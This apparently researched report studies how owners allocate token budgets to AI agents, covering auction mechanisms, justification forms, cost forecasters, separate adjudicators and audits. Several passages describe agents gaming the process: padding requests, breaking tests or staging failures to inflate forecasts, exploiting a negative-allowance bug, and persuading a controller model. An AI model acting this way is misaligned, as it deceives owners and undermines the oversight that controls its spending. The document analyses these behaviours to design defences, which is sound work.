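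In some runs, the models named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. A model may therefore be truthful partly because it recognises a textbook rule. Truthfulness could well be lower under a company's own formula for penalising unused tokens, which no textbook describes. The owner can at least keep the rule simple and explain in the prompt why giving an honest figure scores best.

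The models in these auction and matching studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o date from 2024, and the newest, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that reasoning brings models closer to what the theory predicts. If so, newer models should be more truthful under sound rules and better at exploiting faulty ones. None of the experiments involved a request for tokens or an uncertain forecast.

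### Preferences that change with the prompt

Guo (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that standard truthful mechanisms fail for language models in principle. The argument concerns the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, which extends the second-price auction to other choices. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss that its report causes the others.

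1. VCG's guarantee assumes that each participant has one fixed valuation of the outcomes.
2. A language model can prefer outcome A under one prompt and outcome B under another.
3. The payment depends only on the report, so it cannot distinguish between the two prompts.
4. For some set of prompts, therefore, an agent gains by reporting the valuation it would have had under a prompt it did not receive.

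The claim about changing preferences is plausible. In the matching experiments, calling the applicants job seekers instead of pupils lowered the average truth-telling rate across all the rules from 62% to 58%. But the conclusion does not follow, because Guo's proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment.

For example, suppose a shared token reserve can cover tests or a code review, but not both. One agent values the tests at 3 points and the review at 0 under its actual prompt, but would have valued them at 0 and 8 under a different one. A second agent values them at 5 and 0. If both agents are honest, the tests win by 8 to 0. The first agent gains 3 points and incurs no penalty, because the tests would have won without it.

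If the first agent instead reports the values from the other prompt, the review wins by 8 to 5 and the second agent loses 5 points. Under standard VCG, the first agent is charged those 5 points for an outcome it values at 0, so it ends up 8 points worse off than if it had told the truth. With the sign reversed, it receives 5 points for harming the other agent, so lying leaves it 2 points better off than telling the truth.

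In general, under the standard VCG payment, an agent's net gain equals the total value of the chosen outcome minus an amount that its own report cannot change. An honest report makes VCG choose the outcome with the highest total, so no false report can gain the agent more. This holds even if a different prompt would have given the agent a different valuation, provided its valuation stays the same from its report to the outcome.

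Prompt dependence still causes two practical problems. First, a mid-task message can change the agent's goal and make an earlier, honest report out of date. Second, whoever writes the prompt can set the valuation. If a user writes that failure is unacceptable, an agent can honestly report a very high value for extra tokens. The mechanism then works as designed and gives the tokens to the user who wrote the most insistent prompt. Charging the extra tokens to that user's budget would address the cause, whereas penalizing the agent would not.

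An agent with a stable trained objective avoids both problems because its valuation does not change with the prompt. The guarantee then holds if payments count in that objective. But training might produce an agent that values finished tasks and gives no weight to points. That agent can report that the tests are worth 1,000, outbid any likely rival, and lose nothing it values when it is charged. The charge for such an agent has to take something that helps it finish tasks, such as tokens from its later budget.

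Guo's measurements also suggest that reversals are uncommon. Across 500 game instances, changing the prompt reversed a model's choice at rates of 1.5% to 3.1%, while the models made other mistakes within their planning range at rates of 11% to 19%. The four models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, but by these figures misunderstanding the rule was a larger problem than reversals.

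Guo proposes *obviously strategy-proof* rules, which can help with that problem. Under these rules, the worst result of being honest at each decision is at least as good as the best result of lying. One example is an auction in which the price rises steadily and each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in. Shah and colleagues found that describing a second-price auction this way brought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku closer to truthful bids, but did not help Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose bids were already close to truthful.

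### Agents that do not respond to payoffs

If an agent's requests do not depend on what it stands to gain, it will not pad them strategically, so a rule designed to stop such padding is unnecessary. Checking 1,000 of its requests at 10,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, or about 6% of what 1,000 standard tasks use on average, without preventing any strategic padding. The agent can still forecast badly or ask for too much because it was trained to be cautious, but the owner can correct those errors from past records without any penalty.

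An agent may ignore the penalty for unused tokens but still inflate its requests because a larger grant helps it finish its task. To check whether the grant affects its requests, owners can use the earlier test with two copies of the agent, only one of which believes that its figure will set the grant. To check whether the penalty affects them, owners can vary its stated size, for instance between 0, 20 and 200 points per 100,000 unused tokens, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

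| | Requests fall as the charge rises | Requests ignore the charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests are larger when they set the grant** | A well-chosen charge can reduce padding | The agent pads and the charge does not stop it, so the owner needs outside estimates or firm limits |
| **Requests are the same either way** | A charge mainly risks making requests too small | Incentive rules add cost and bring little |

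A charge can do harm in the lower left cell. If an agent would have honestly asked for 200,000 tokens, with no padding, but asks for 100,000 because of the charge, its chance of finishing falls from 90% to 60%.

The result applies only to the model and prompts that the owner tested. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent can change how the agent responds to incentives without visible sign, so an owner should repeat the comparisons after each change of model. Varying the charge over 50 tasks takes 150 forecasts. If each forecast uses 6% as many tokens as a standard task, roughly the upper limit that Bai and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, the comparison uses about as many tokens as nine standard tasks.

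## Structured justifications checked against independent cost estimates

If an agent pads its requests despite a charge for unused tokens, the adjudicator needs another way to judge how many tokens the task will need. One approach is to have the agent fill in a structured justification, a form stating what it has done and what remains. The adjudicator then checks the facts on the form and compares the amount requested with an estimate made independently of the agent's figure.

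### The request form

Suppose an agent began the standard task with 100,000 tokens, has nearly used them up, and can see that it will not finish. It might fill in the form like this.

| Field | Example entry | What the adjudicator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | The bug is reproduced and nine of 14 failing tests now pass | All of it, by running the tests |
| Work left | Change one more file and fix five tests | That five tests fail, but not that the list is complete |
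| Range with a probability | 200,000 tokens in total will suffice with probability 0.75, and 400,000 with certainty | Nothing yet, except against an independent estimate |
| Evidence | The test command, its output and the changed files | All of it, by rerunning the command |
| If refused | The partial fix is saved and another session could resume it | That the files exist, but not how much a delay would hurt |
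| When to stop | Stop at 200,000 if fewer than 12 tests pass | Nothing in advance, but software can enforce it |

Once the agent has ruled out a need of 100,000 tokens, the probability that it needs 200,000 rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and the probability that it needs 400,000 rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Before the work started, 200,000 tokens would have covered 90% of cases. The agent must now request 400,000 in total for the same coverage. The request is honest, but an adjudicator who saw only the two totals might take the increase for padding.

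The stopping rule is useful because the adjudicator can enforce it without trusting the agent. For example, software can pause the run at 200,000 tokens, count the passing tests and hold back the rest of the grant if there are fewer than 12. The agent could still propose a rule that is too easy to meet, so the adjudicator should be free to set a stricter one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, asks for similar material when it examines a project's cost estimate. *Look at Recent GAO Audits* (Leotta, 2025) lists its requests, which include a technical description of the project, a breakdown of the work, the documents behind the figures and the estimating model in its original file format. With the original file, an auditor can change an assumption and see how the total changes, which a printed summary doesn't allow. For an agent, the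 equivalent is a command that the adjudicator can rerun.

### Claims that constrain a padder

An agent can write "this module is unusually complicated" whether or not it is true. If that claim led to larger grants, agents with simple modules would make it too. It would soon be as common in padded requests as in honest ones, and the adjudicator could not use it to tell them apart. The same applies to an agent's account of how much harm a refusal would do, and to the probabilities it states, unless someone later scores them against the outcome.

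The adjudicator can check a claim that five tests fail by running the tests, so an agent with only one failing test would be caught if it made this claim. But the agent could make the claim true by breaking four more tests before filling in the form.

Much evidence is like this: an agent can fake it, but only with some effort. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study the problem in a theoretical model of people or firms competing for identical items, such as research grants. An applicant whose true merit is *θ* can display a higher level *s* at a cost of

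*η* × (*s* − *θ*),

where *η* is the cost of each unit of exaggeration. Winning an item is worth 1. If the higher level raises an applicant's chance of winning by 0.4, exaggerating pays whenever it costs less than 0.4. An unverifiable sentence has an *η* of zero, so it always pays. A test that the adjudicator runs on an untouched copy of the code has a very high *η*.

In this model, the best rule never leads to just a small amount of exaggeration. It ranks applicants strictly by what they display over some ranges of merit, even though they waste effort on looking better, and partly randomises who wins over others, so that exaggerating gains nothing. When there are enough items for a sizeable share of applicants, the randomised range lies around the cutoff. An adjudicator with many borderline requests and a limited pool might similarly do better to draw lots among them than to reward the one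 with the slightly more alarming test log. This goes beyond the model, however, because agents ask for different amounts and the model's items are all the same.

### Sources of an independent estimate

The simplest independent estimate is the median cost of similar past tasks. A statistical predictor learns from past runs which features of a task, or of the work so far, are associated with high token use. An owner can also ask a second model or a human expert to inspect the task. An expert may spot a difficulty that no earlier task had, but experts' difficulty ratings are only weakly linked to token costs, and few owners will want to pay for a person's time on every request.

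Ouyang and colleagues compared three of these sources, but used the agent's own model, queried separately from the working run, instead of a second model. The table shows the mean error in tokens for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. TokenCast is their statistical predictor, published in September 2026.

| Source of the forecast | Total use, forecast before the work starts | Remaining use, forecast during the work |
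|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| The agent's model, asked separately | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before the agent starts work, the choice of forecasting method makes little difference. The plain median is only about a quarter less accurate than TokenCast, and with Claude Opus 4.6 the model's own forecast had a lower error than TokenCast (139,000 tokens versus 151,000). Across all the tasks and models tested, TokenCast's error before work began was on average 2.2% higher than that of the best alternative. TokenCast becomes more accurate than the alternatives once the agent has done some work, which is when most requests for more tokens would arrive.

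Repeatedly asking a model for forecasts can use more tokens than the work itself. When the researchers used such forecasts to decide when to stop a run, the forecasts took an average of 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 134,000 for the work. Bai and colleagues found that a single forecast from GPT-5.2 uses far fewer tokens. TokenCast's forecasts use no tokens and take about 33 milliseconds of computing over a whole run.

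### How TokenCast forecasts the rest of a run

TokenCast takes into account that an agent rereads its growing record at each model call. It treats the cost of a stretch of work as

*C* = *nL* + *b*,

where *n* is the number of calls, *L* is the length of the input at the start, and *b* covers everything the agent has added since, including the cost of rereading it. In one run, an agent answered a question about a long document in six calls, starting from an input of 129,714 tokens:

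6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens.

The agent had its answer after the first call. But it couldn't save the answer because the file already existed, and resolving this took more calls of about 130,000 tokens each. TokenCast forecast 526,000 tokens at the start and raised its forecast to 835,000 after the failed save.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the predictor on recorded runs from a collection of 11,712, which covers six models and 240 tasks. After each call, the predictor forecasts how many calls remain and how much the input will grow, and combines the results with a direct forecast of the remaining cost. Three of the most influential variables at this stage are the size of the last call's input, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and the number of recent calls without progress.

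For GPT-5.4's coding runs, forecasts made during the work were off by 80,000 tokens on average, about 28% of the average remaining use of 286,000. In repeated runs across all task types, TokenCast's 90% ranges contained the true remaining use 91.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the model's own ranges, but TokenCast's ranges were 379,000 tokens wide on average. An adjudicator could use ranges like these to catch a request for several times the likely need, but most requests padded by a third would fall inside them.

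The researchers also replayed 288 recorded coding runs under seven budgets and stopped each run as soon as its forecast total exceeded the budget. The same number of runs reached their end as under a plain limit of the same size, but token use was 21.3% lower on average because runs that would have hit the limit anyway stopped sooner. The saving was 34.6% under the tightest budget and 7.8% under the loosest. Runs that reached their end had not necessarily solved the task, which GPT-5.4 did in only about four runs in ten. Because the runs were recordings, the agents could not change their behaviour in response to the forecast.

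A predictor needs records from the kind of work whose cost it will predict. On a type of task missing from its training data, TokenCast's error during the work was 47% higher than the model's own forecast error, but it was 15% lower after 20 tasks of that type were added. Moving to different agent software also removed most of TokenCast's advantage over the plain median.

### Whether an agent could steer the forecast

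An agent can't change TokenCast's estimate by arguing, but it can change what TokenCast measures. It writes its own to-do list, so it can easily split one item into five. It also chooses when to run a test that it expects to fail. At the start of a task, TokenCast relies on the task's wording, and an agent that delegates work to helper agents writes that wording for them.

One recorded coding run suggests how much an agent could gain by staging a failure just before a budget request. At the fourteenth call, the agent failed to reproduce a bug, and the upper end of TokenCast's range for the run's total was 368,000 tokens. After the next call worked around the problem and the checks passed, the upper end fell to 299,000. The run used 243,000 tokens in total. If an adjudicator had used the upper end as a ceiling, the agent could have requested about 70,000 more tokens after the failure than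 after the success. A call in that run used roughly 13,000 tokens, so staging a failure could gain the agent about five times the tokens it used, if a staged failure moves the forecast as much as this real one did.

The agents in these recordings had nothing to gain from a high forecast, so their to-do lists and failures were reliable signs of trouble. Those signs would become less reliable once larger grants depended on them. An owner can remove the inputs that are easiest to fake, starting with the to-do list, or rerun a failed test before counting it. Forecasting only from the original task description avoids nearly all of the problem but loses much of the accuracy. In the coding runs, TokenCast's error was 20% lower than the median's for forecasts made before the work began and 38% lower for those made during it.

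An agent's behaviour is still good evidence when faking it would mean giving up something the agent values. *Screening Budgets* (Wagner, Miller and Zeckhauser, 2004) applies this idea to divisions of an organisation that all want more money. In its model, productive divisions have more use for materials than for staff. Headquarters offers a larger total budget to any division that accepts less for staff and more for materials. Unproductive divisions would like the larger total but not the mix, so they decline.

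In their numerical example, this offer recovers 37% of what headquarters loses by giving every division the same fixed budget, compared with 14% for letting divisions move a fixed total freely between the two uses. In data from a large electricity and infrastructure company, units that overspent on materials received more money that year and a larger budget the next, which fits the pattern.

An owner of AI agents could offer extra tokens that can be used only for running tests. The offer would appeal most to an agent whose task really needs a lot of testing. It would also restrict honest agents to a mix of work that may not suit them, just as the productive divisions in the model end up with too few staff.

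### Setting a ceiling on the standard example

Suppose the adjudicator has an independent estimate and grants any request up to some percentage (the tolerance) above it. For the standard task, the mean estimate is 160,000 tokens. The table shows the results at different tolerances if each agent knows its true need and requests as much as the rule allows.

| Tolerance above the mean | Ceiling (tokens) | Tasks that need more than the ceiling | Most that a 100,000-token task can get | Mean slack |
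|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160,000 | 40% | 1.6 times its need | 36,000 |
| 25% | 200,000 | 10% | 2 times | 60,000 |
| 87.5% | 300,000 | 10% | 3 times | 150,000 |
| 150% | 400,000 | 0% | 4 times | 240,000 |

With a tolerance of 25%, the ceiling is 200,000 tokens, so the check refuses every task that needs 400,000. A tolerance of 150% admits those tasks, but it also lets an agent request four times what a 100,000-token task needs. A compromise ceiling of 300,000 tokens is worse than the 200,000-token ceiling because it allows two and a half times as much slack without letting any more tasks finish.

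A tolerance set as a percentage above the mean also treats tasks unequally. Suppose two other tasks each need 160,000 tokens on average. One always needs exactly 160,000, while the other needs 100,000 with probability 0.8 and 400,000 with probability 0.2. A 25% tolerance gives both a ceiling of 200,000, so an agent can pad its request for the predictable task by 40,000 tokens, but one time in five it is refused the 400,000 it needs for the other.

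Setting the ceiling at the 90% quantile corrects this. The ceiling is then 160,000 for the predictable task, 200,000 for the standard one and 400,000 for the task with the larger risk. The owner chooses how often to refuse an honest request, and the ceiling adjusts to the spread of each task's likely cost.

The adjudicator still can't tell from a quantile which kind of task it is facing. Under the 90% ceiling, standard tasks that need 100,000 tokens can get twice that, while the adjudicator refuses the one in ten that needs 400,000. It needs evidence about the particular task to tell them apart.

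As an invented example, suppose that after the first edit, tests fail in other parts of the program in 80% of the tasks that need 400,000 tokens, 20% of those that need 200,000 and 5% of those that need 100,000. Among all tasks, 17% show such failures. Nearly half of those tasks need 400,000 tokens, so their 90% quantile is 400,000. For the other 83% of tasks, the 90% quantile stays at 200,000.

| Rule | Tasks refused what they need | Mean slack if all agents ask for the ceiling |
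|---|---|---|
| 200,000 for every task | 10% | 60,000 |
| 400,000 for every task | 0% | 240,000 |
| 400,000 if other tests fail, otherwise 200,000 | 2% | 78,000 |
| The same rule when every agent fakes the failures | 0% | 240,000 |

Considering one piece of evidence removes four-fifths of the wrongful refusals and adds 18,000 tokens of slack per task. If agents can fake that evidence, the whole benefit disappears, and the adjudicator is effectively granting every agent 400,000 tokens. An owner who noticed this and stopped counting the failures as evidence would be back to the single ceiling of 200,000 tokens.

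The estimate also has to be updated as the work proceeds. When the agent in the form above asks for more, it has already shown that its task needs more than 100,000 tokens, and such tasks need 250,000 on average. If the adjudicator still applied a ceiling of 200,000 from the original estimate, it would refuse one in four of the tasks that reach this point.

### Estimates in government procurement

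US federal agencies have long used independent estimates when they buy services. Officials write down what the work should cost before they ask contractors for proposals. They then use the figure to plan funding, judge whether a proposed price is reasonable, and negotiate.

GAO's *Service Contracts* (2017) examined 76 contracts and orders from six departments and found that 62 had an independent cost estimate. The sample was random but too small to represent all federal contracts. Most of the estimates did not include their data sources and methods, so officials who relied on them might have to repeat work to validate the figures. An adjudicator that receives only "160,000 tokens" from an estimator has the same problem, because it can't tell whether the number comes from 500 similar tasks or from a guess.

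Some officials had skipped the estimate because they thought research work was too unpredictable. But eight other research contracts had estimates, and health department officials said that some kinds of labour could be estimated even when the full requirements were unclear. Partial estimates also suit coding agents. It may be unclear how long a bug will take to find, but the cost of ten more runs of the test suite is easy to work out.

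GAO asked whether agencies prepared estimates and whether the estimates were useful in planning, so its counts do not measure how much overpricing they prevented. Procurement officials can also check a price against competing offers or past prices for similar work, which the owner of a single agent lacks. Federal rules give these comparisons preference over an internal estimate.

### Predictions in job schedulers

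Under *backfilling*, a supercomputer scheduler lets a short job jump ahead in the queue if it will finish before the first waiting job is due to start. The scheduler therefore needs an estimate of how long each job will run, and it traditionally uses the time limit the user requested.

Researchers had long known that predictions from past jobs were more accurate than users' estimates, but using those predictions as limits would have killed too many jobs. One earlier study took the average run time of a user's similar jobs and added one and a half standard deviations as a safety margin. About 20% of jobs still ran longer than predicted.

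*Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) proposes using two separate numbers. The scheduler still kills a job when it reaches the user's estimated run time, but it plans with its own prediction, the average run time of that user's last two finished jobs. If the job outlasts the prediction, the scheduler plans with the user's estimate instead.

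They simulated the method on records of about 409,000 jobs from four machines. Without the fallback, the predictions were up to twice as accurate as users' estimates, but performance was up to ten times worse. When a job outlasted its prediction, the scheduler calculated that processors were about to become free and stopped letting short jobs through. With the fallback, and with the shortest suitable jobs going first, both accuracy and performance improved significantly. At the time, no production scheduler had adopted such predictions.

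This design limits the harm from padded requests without having to detect them. A user who requests ten hours for a one-hour job no longer distorts the schedule much, because the scheduler plans for one hour if the last two jobs took that long. An owner of AI agents could likewise let an agent use up to 400,000 tokens but plan the shared pool around a forecast of 160,000. The pool must then be large enough to cover the tasks that exceed the forecast.

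The user can still influence the prediction. Someone with a long job could run two trivial ones first, so that the scheduler predicts a short run and lets the long job jump the queue. Similarly, an agent whose forecast depends on its last few tasks could waste tokens on easy tasks to raise the forecast for the next one.

### How the comparison breaks down

Federal officials prepare their estimates before proposals arrive, and an estimator for agents should also commit to its figure before it sees the request. Suppose an estimator would have said 160,000 tokens, but after seeing a request for *R* it moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. With a tolerance *t*, the request passes if

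*R* ≤ (1 + *t*) × (160,000 + *w* × (*R* − 160,000)).

With a tolerance of 25% and no influence, the limit is 200,000 tokens. If the estimator moves halfway toward the requested amount, the limit rises to about 267,000. If it moves four-fifths of the way, there is no limit, because each extra token requested raises the amount allowed by a full token. Persuasive wording on the form could shift the estimate in the same way. The estimator should therefore record a figure based on the task alone, and the adjudicator should then change it only for evidence it has checked.

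An estimate can also be wrong in the same way as the request. Models tend to underestimate token use, so an agent and a second model may well both estimate 100,000 tokens for a task that needs 200,000. The request then appears to be confirmed, but the task still fails. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 100,000 tokens, they will typically differ by about 141,000 when their errors are unrelated, but by only about 45,000 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Comparing both forecasts with actual use on past tasks reveals the shared error that a comparison between the two would miss.

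Estimates based on past records can also repeat the requester's habits. In one case that GAO reviewed, an Education Department official working alone estimated the cost of an $807,000 contract from past experience with the same contractor. That experience is valuable, but if the contractor had been slow or expensive before, the new estimate would probably include the same delays or high prices. A median of one agent's past runs has the same weakness, so runs by several different agents on the same tasks would make a better baseline.

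The comparison also misses slack in budgets that agents never ask to increase. Wagner and colleagues point out that traditional budget inspections cover only units that overspend, so they miss those whose budgets should shrink. Similarly, an agent whose first grant is already twice what its task needs never fills in the request form. The owner therefore also has to compare some initial grants with independent estimates.

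Filling in the form uses tokens, and an honest agent uses as many as one that pads its request. Suppose the form takes 10,000 tokens. An agent that needs only another 8,000 to finish its task would use more on the request than on the remaining work, while one that hopes to gain 200,000 by padding will still fill it in. A longer form would therefore deter small honest requests before it deterred any serious padding.

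The form works better if true entries take less work to produce than false ones. An honest agent has usually run the tests already and only has to attach the output, whereas an agent padding its request has to break something first to get a failing result. A long essay on why the task is difficult takes both agents the same effort. Small requests can go through with just the test output and the token record, as long as the owner asks for the full form once the requests for one task total more than, say, 50,000 tokens.

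## Separate models and auditors that decide on requests

Once an agent has submitted its form, someone or something has to weigh the request against the independent estimate and decide. Letting the agent itself decide would take the least extra work because it already knows the task, but in the one direct test so far, an agent ruling on its own budget usually voted to continue.

### When the agent decides for itself

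Ramp ran that test with a coding agent built on GPT-5.4, which worked on issues from SWE-bench Verified with a budget of 50,000 tokens per issue. The prompt showed a running token count and warned that the agent would fail the task if it exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, agents never mentioned the budget, and neither their success nor their token use changed noticeably. Ramp then told the agent that its grade would fall as it used more tokens, but this also had no effect. Ramp also supplied the request tool mentioned earlier, which the agent never called in over 5,000 turns.

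So Ramp required the agent to either extend its run or end it when it reached the limit. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when the prompt made approval the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt listed both options neutrally. An 18-point change from wording alone suggests that the state of the work had limited influence. Ramp did not report how many of these runs would have succeeded, so the rates don't show how many approvals were mistakes.

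The agent had little reason to stop. Its instructions were to finish the task, ending the run meant failing, and no penalty for using extra tokens affected its decisions.

Models also judge their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate actions such as code patches, either in the conversation where the model had just produced them or in a new conversation where the user supplied them. It measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On code patches, AUC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The ratings rose mainly for faulty patches, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the patch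 did not by itself cause the bias.

A new conversation therefore removes much of the leniency, even if the same model decides on the request. It doesn't change the mistakes the model tends to make or the behavior its instructions reward.

### What separation involves

An adjudicator can differ from the worker in its stake in the task, in the information it sees and in the model behind it.

The conflict over stakes is clearest in work on permissions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how a separate agent reviews each request by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox, a restricted workspace. They argue that the main agent, which OpenAI optimises to complete the user's task, comes under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action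 should run, and developers can test and improve its policy separately.

A budget adjudicator's owner has to grade it on both the value of finished work and the cost of the tokens. If it is graded only on finished tasks, it has the same incentive as the worker to get every request approved, while grading it only on tokens saved rewards it for refusing them all.

The adjudicator should rely on evidence that the worker did not write for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks an agent's commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When the engineers included both, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A budget adjudicator can't copy this design completely because it needs test results, which are tool output,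 but it can rerun the tests itself.

The worker's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such evidence. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's reported confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If an agent estimates a 90% chance of finishing, that figure may mostly indicate that it would keep working.

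The software also has to enforce this separation. In *Concordat* (2026), a design for running agents, a model can request certain steps, but only an approver outside the model can decide on them. When an agent hands work to a helper, the helper's allowance comes out of the agent's own, so they can't spend the same tokens twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, so until the next version fixed this, an agent could have gained 50,000 tokens without approval by giving a helper minus 50,000.

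Fixed rules can also decide requests in place of a model. Microsoft describes a system called TokenOps that adds up spending across a run and applies fixed policies before the next action. Such rules aren't biased by an interest in the task and take almost no compute to apply, but they can't distinguish between a run that is one test away from success and one that is stuck.

### Six controllers and 100 stopped runs

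Ramp then separated the two jobs. When the worker reached its limit, it froze, and another model, the controller, decided whether it should continue. The controller saw a snapshot with the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the worker's view of its own progress. Approval earned 1 point if the worker went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while denial earned half a point either way.

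Ramp built a set of 100 stopped runs, half of which would succeed with more tokens. A controller that ignored the snapshot would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions with the snapshot alone and with four additions to the prompt.

| Controller | Snapshot only | "About half succeed" | The task's true probability | A colleague's correct advice | A colleague's wrong advice |
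|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 52 | 100 | 98 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 56 | 100 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 60 | 100 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 62 | 100 | 64 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 61 | 100 | 90 | 34 |

Tossing a coin for each of 100 cases would give between 40 and 60 correct decisions about 95% of the time. With the snapshot alone, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than that. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.585 points per case, compared with 0.5 for approving everything and 0.75 for a perfect controller, so it achieved about a third of the possible improvement over approving everything.

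The perfect scores in the middle column show only that all six models can compare a number with one half, and no real adjudicator has that number.

Following a colleague's advice can be reasonable, even though the results for wrong advice look alarming. A controller that is right 56% of the time by itself does better to follow anyone who is right more often, and this one had no record of how reliable its colleague was. Warning it that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. The practical danger is that anyone who can add a recommendation to the prompt largely makes the decision, and that could include a worker that deliberately tries to persuade the controller.

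Ramp markets spending controls for AI agents, so the experiment's conclusion that companies need such controls outside the agent favours its business. Ramp published the work on its own site without peer review, and it mentions further robustness checks without giving their results.

One of its claims also conflicts with its own figures. Ramp writes that, with the snapshot alone, four of the six controllers approved "in almost every case". But GPT-5.4 correctly approved 58% of the runs that would succeed. It was right on 40% of the runs that would fail, so it approved the other 60%. Its overall approval rate was therefore 59%, and the same calculation gives between 53% and 59% for all six models. The controllers did poorly because they approved good and bad runs at similar rates.

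The experiment also provides little evidence about padding, because the worker never named an amount, the controller's only options were yes and no, and the worker had no reason to make its snapshot look better than it was.

### When a request deserves approval

The decision itself follows a simple rule. Let *V* be the value of a finished task, *p* the probability that the extra grant gets it finished, and *c* the expected cost of the extra tokens. If unfinished work is worth nothing, approving is worth *pV* − *c* and refusing is worth zero, so the adjudicator should approve when

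*p* × *V* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*V*.

The rule leaves out tokens the agent has already used, because neither decision recovers them. If the unfinished work has value *S*, approval can add only *V* − *S*, so *V* − *S* replaces *V* in the rule. Ramp's scoring corresponds to a cost of half the value of a finished task.

In the standard example, an agent that has used 100,000 tokens without finishing has a 0.75 chance of finishing with another 100,000. The adjudicator should approve the extra tokens if *V*, the value of the finished task in tokens, exceeds about 133,000 (100,000 / 0.75).

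Suppose the agent asks for 300,000 more tokens instead. The additional 200,000 raise its chance of finishing by 0.25. If unused tokens return to the pool, expected use rises by 50,000, so the larger grant is better when the task is worth more than 200,000 tokens. If the grant stays reserved for this task, the owner gives up the full 200,000, so the task must be worth more than 800,000. The adjudicator should therefore apply the rule to each possible increase, since the first 100,000 tokens of a request may be worth granting even when the rest are not.

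How accurately the adjudicator must estimate *p* depends on the stakes. If a finished fix is worth $20 and the extra tokens cost $1, approval is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5%, so estimates of 20% and 80% lead to the same decision. At these stakes, a mediocre controller can do worse than approving every request. On Ramp's balanced set, Opus 4.7 approved 72% of the runs that would succeed and 38% of those that would fail. Those decisions would yield an average net gain of $6.65 per request, compared with $9 for approving everything.

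On the same set, Opus 4.7's decisions beat both approving everything and refusing everything only if the extra tokens cost between about 31% and 65% of a finished task's value. Even a controller that knew the stakes might not adjust to them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models hardly changed how often they chose to answer as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, even when their stated confidence was informative.

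### Why the probability is hard to estimate

An unfinished run contains little information about how it will end. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 2,840 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified that were still going after 20 steps. Predictors that read the run reached an AUC of about 0.62, while a count of how many of 16 other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. Reading the run added nothing measurable to predictions that already accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model working on it.

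The predictors were simple text classifiers and small language models, and a stronger controller may make better predictions from the same record. A controller facing a new task also won't have 16 earlier attempts at it. The nearest substitute is an independent estimate based on similar past tasks, and it needs to include how often those tasks succeeded and how much of their budget they used.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs, including repeated attempts at the same issue. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same issue (AUC about 0.50). They also replayed the records to compare continuing an attempt with restarting under the same total budget. Continuing solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget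 and stopping rule. An adjudicator that refuses more tokens because an attempt looks poor, and then approves a fresh attempt, will usually solve fewer issues at a higher average cost.

Predictors can still save tokens by identifying tasks that are likely to fail. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports savings of 14.6% to 20.4% when the target was to stop no more than about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. If 70% of runs would succeed, stopping 5% of those loses an average of 3.5% of a finished task's value per run. Under the approval rule, saving about 17% of the tokens is then worthwhile only if a run costs more than about a fifth of what a finished task is worth.

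### Audits after the decision

When the adjudicator can't judge requests well in advance, it can approve most of them quickly and check a random sample later. Suppose padding gains the agent *g*. If an audit catches it, the agent loses that gain and pays a penalty *F*. With an audit probability *q*, padding is worth

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*,

which falls to zero when

*q* = *g*/(*g* + *F*).

With a penalty nine times the gain, auditing 10% of requests removes the expected gain. With a penalty equal to the gain, the owner must audit half, and with no penalty beyond the lost gain, all of them. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) contains a more general version, in which the lowest sufficient audit probability is

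(payoff from lying − payoff from honesty) / (payoff from lying − payoff if caught).

If honesty pays zero, lying *g* and being caught −*F*, this reduces to the formula above.

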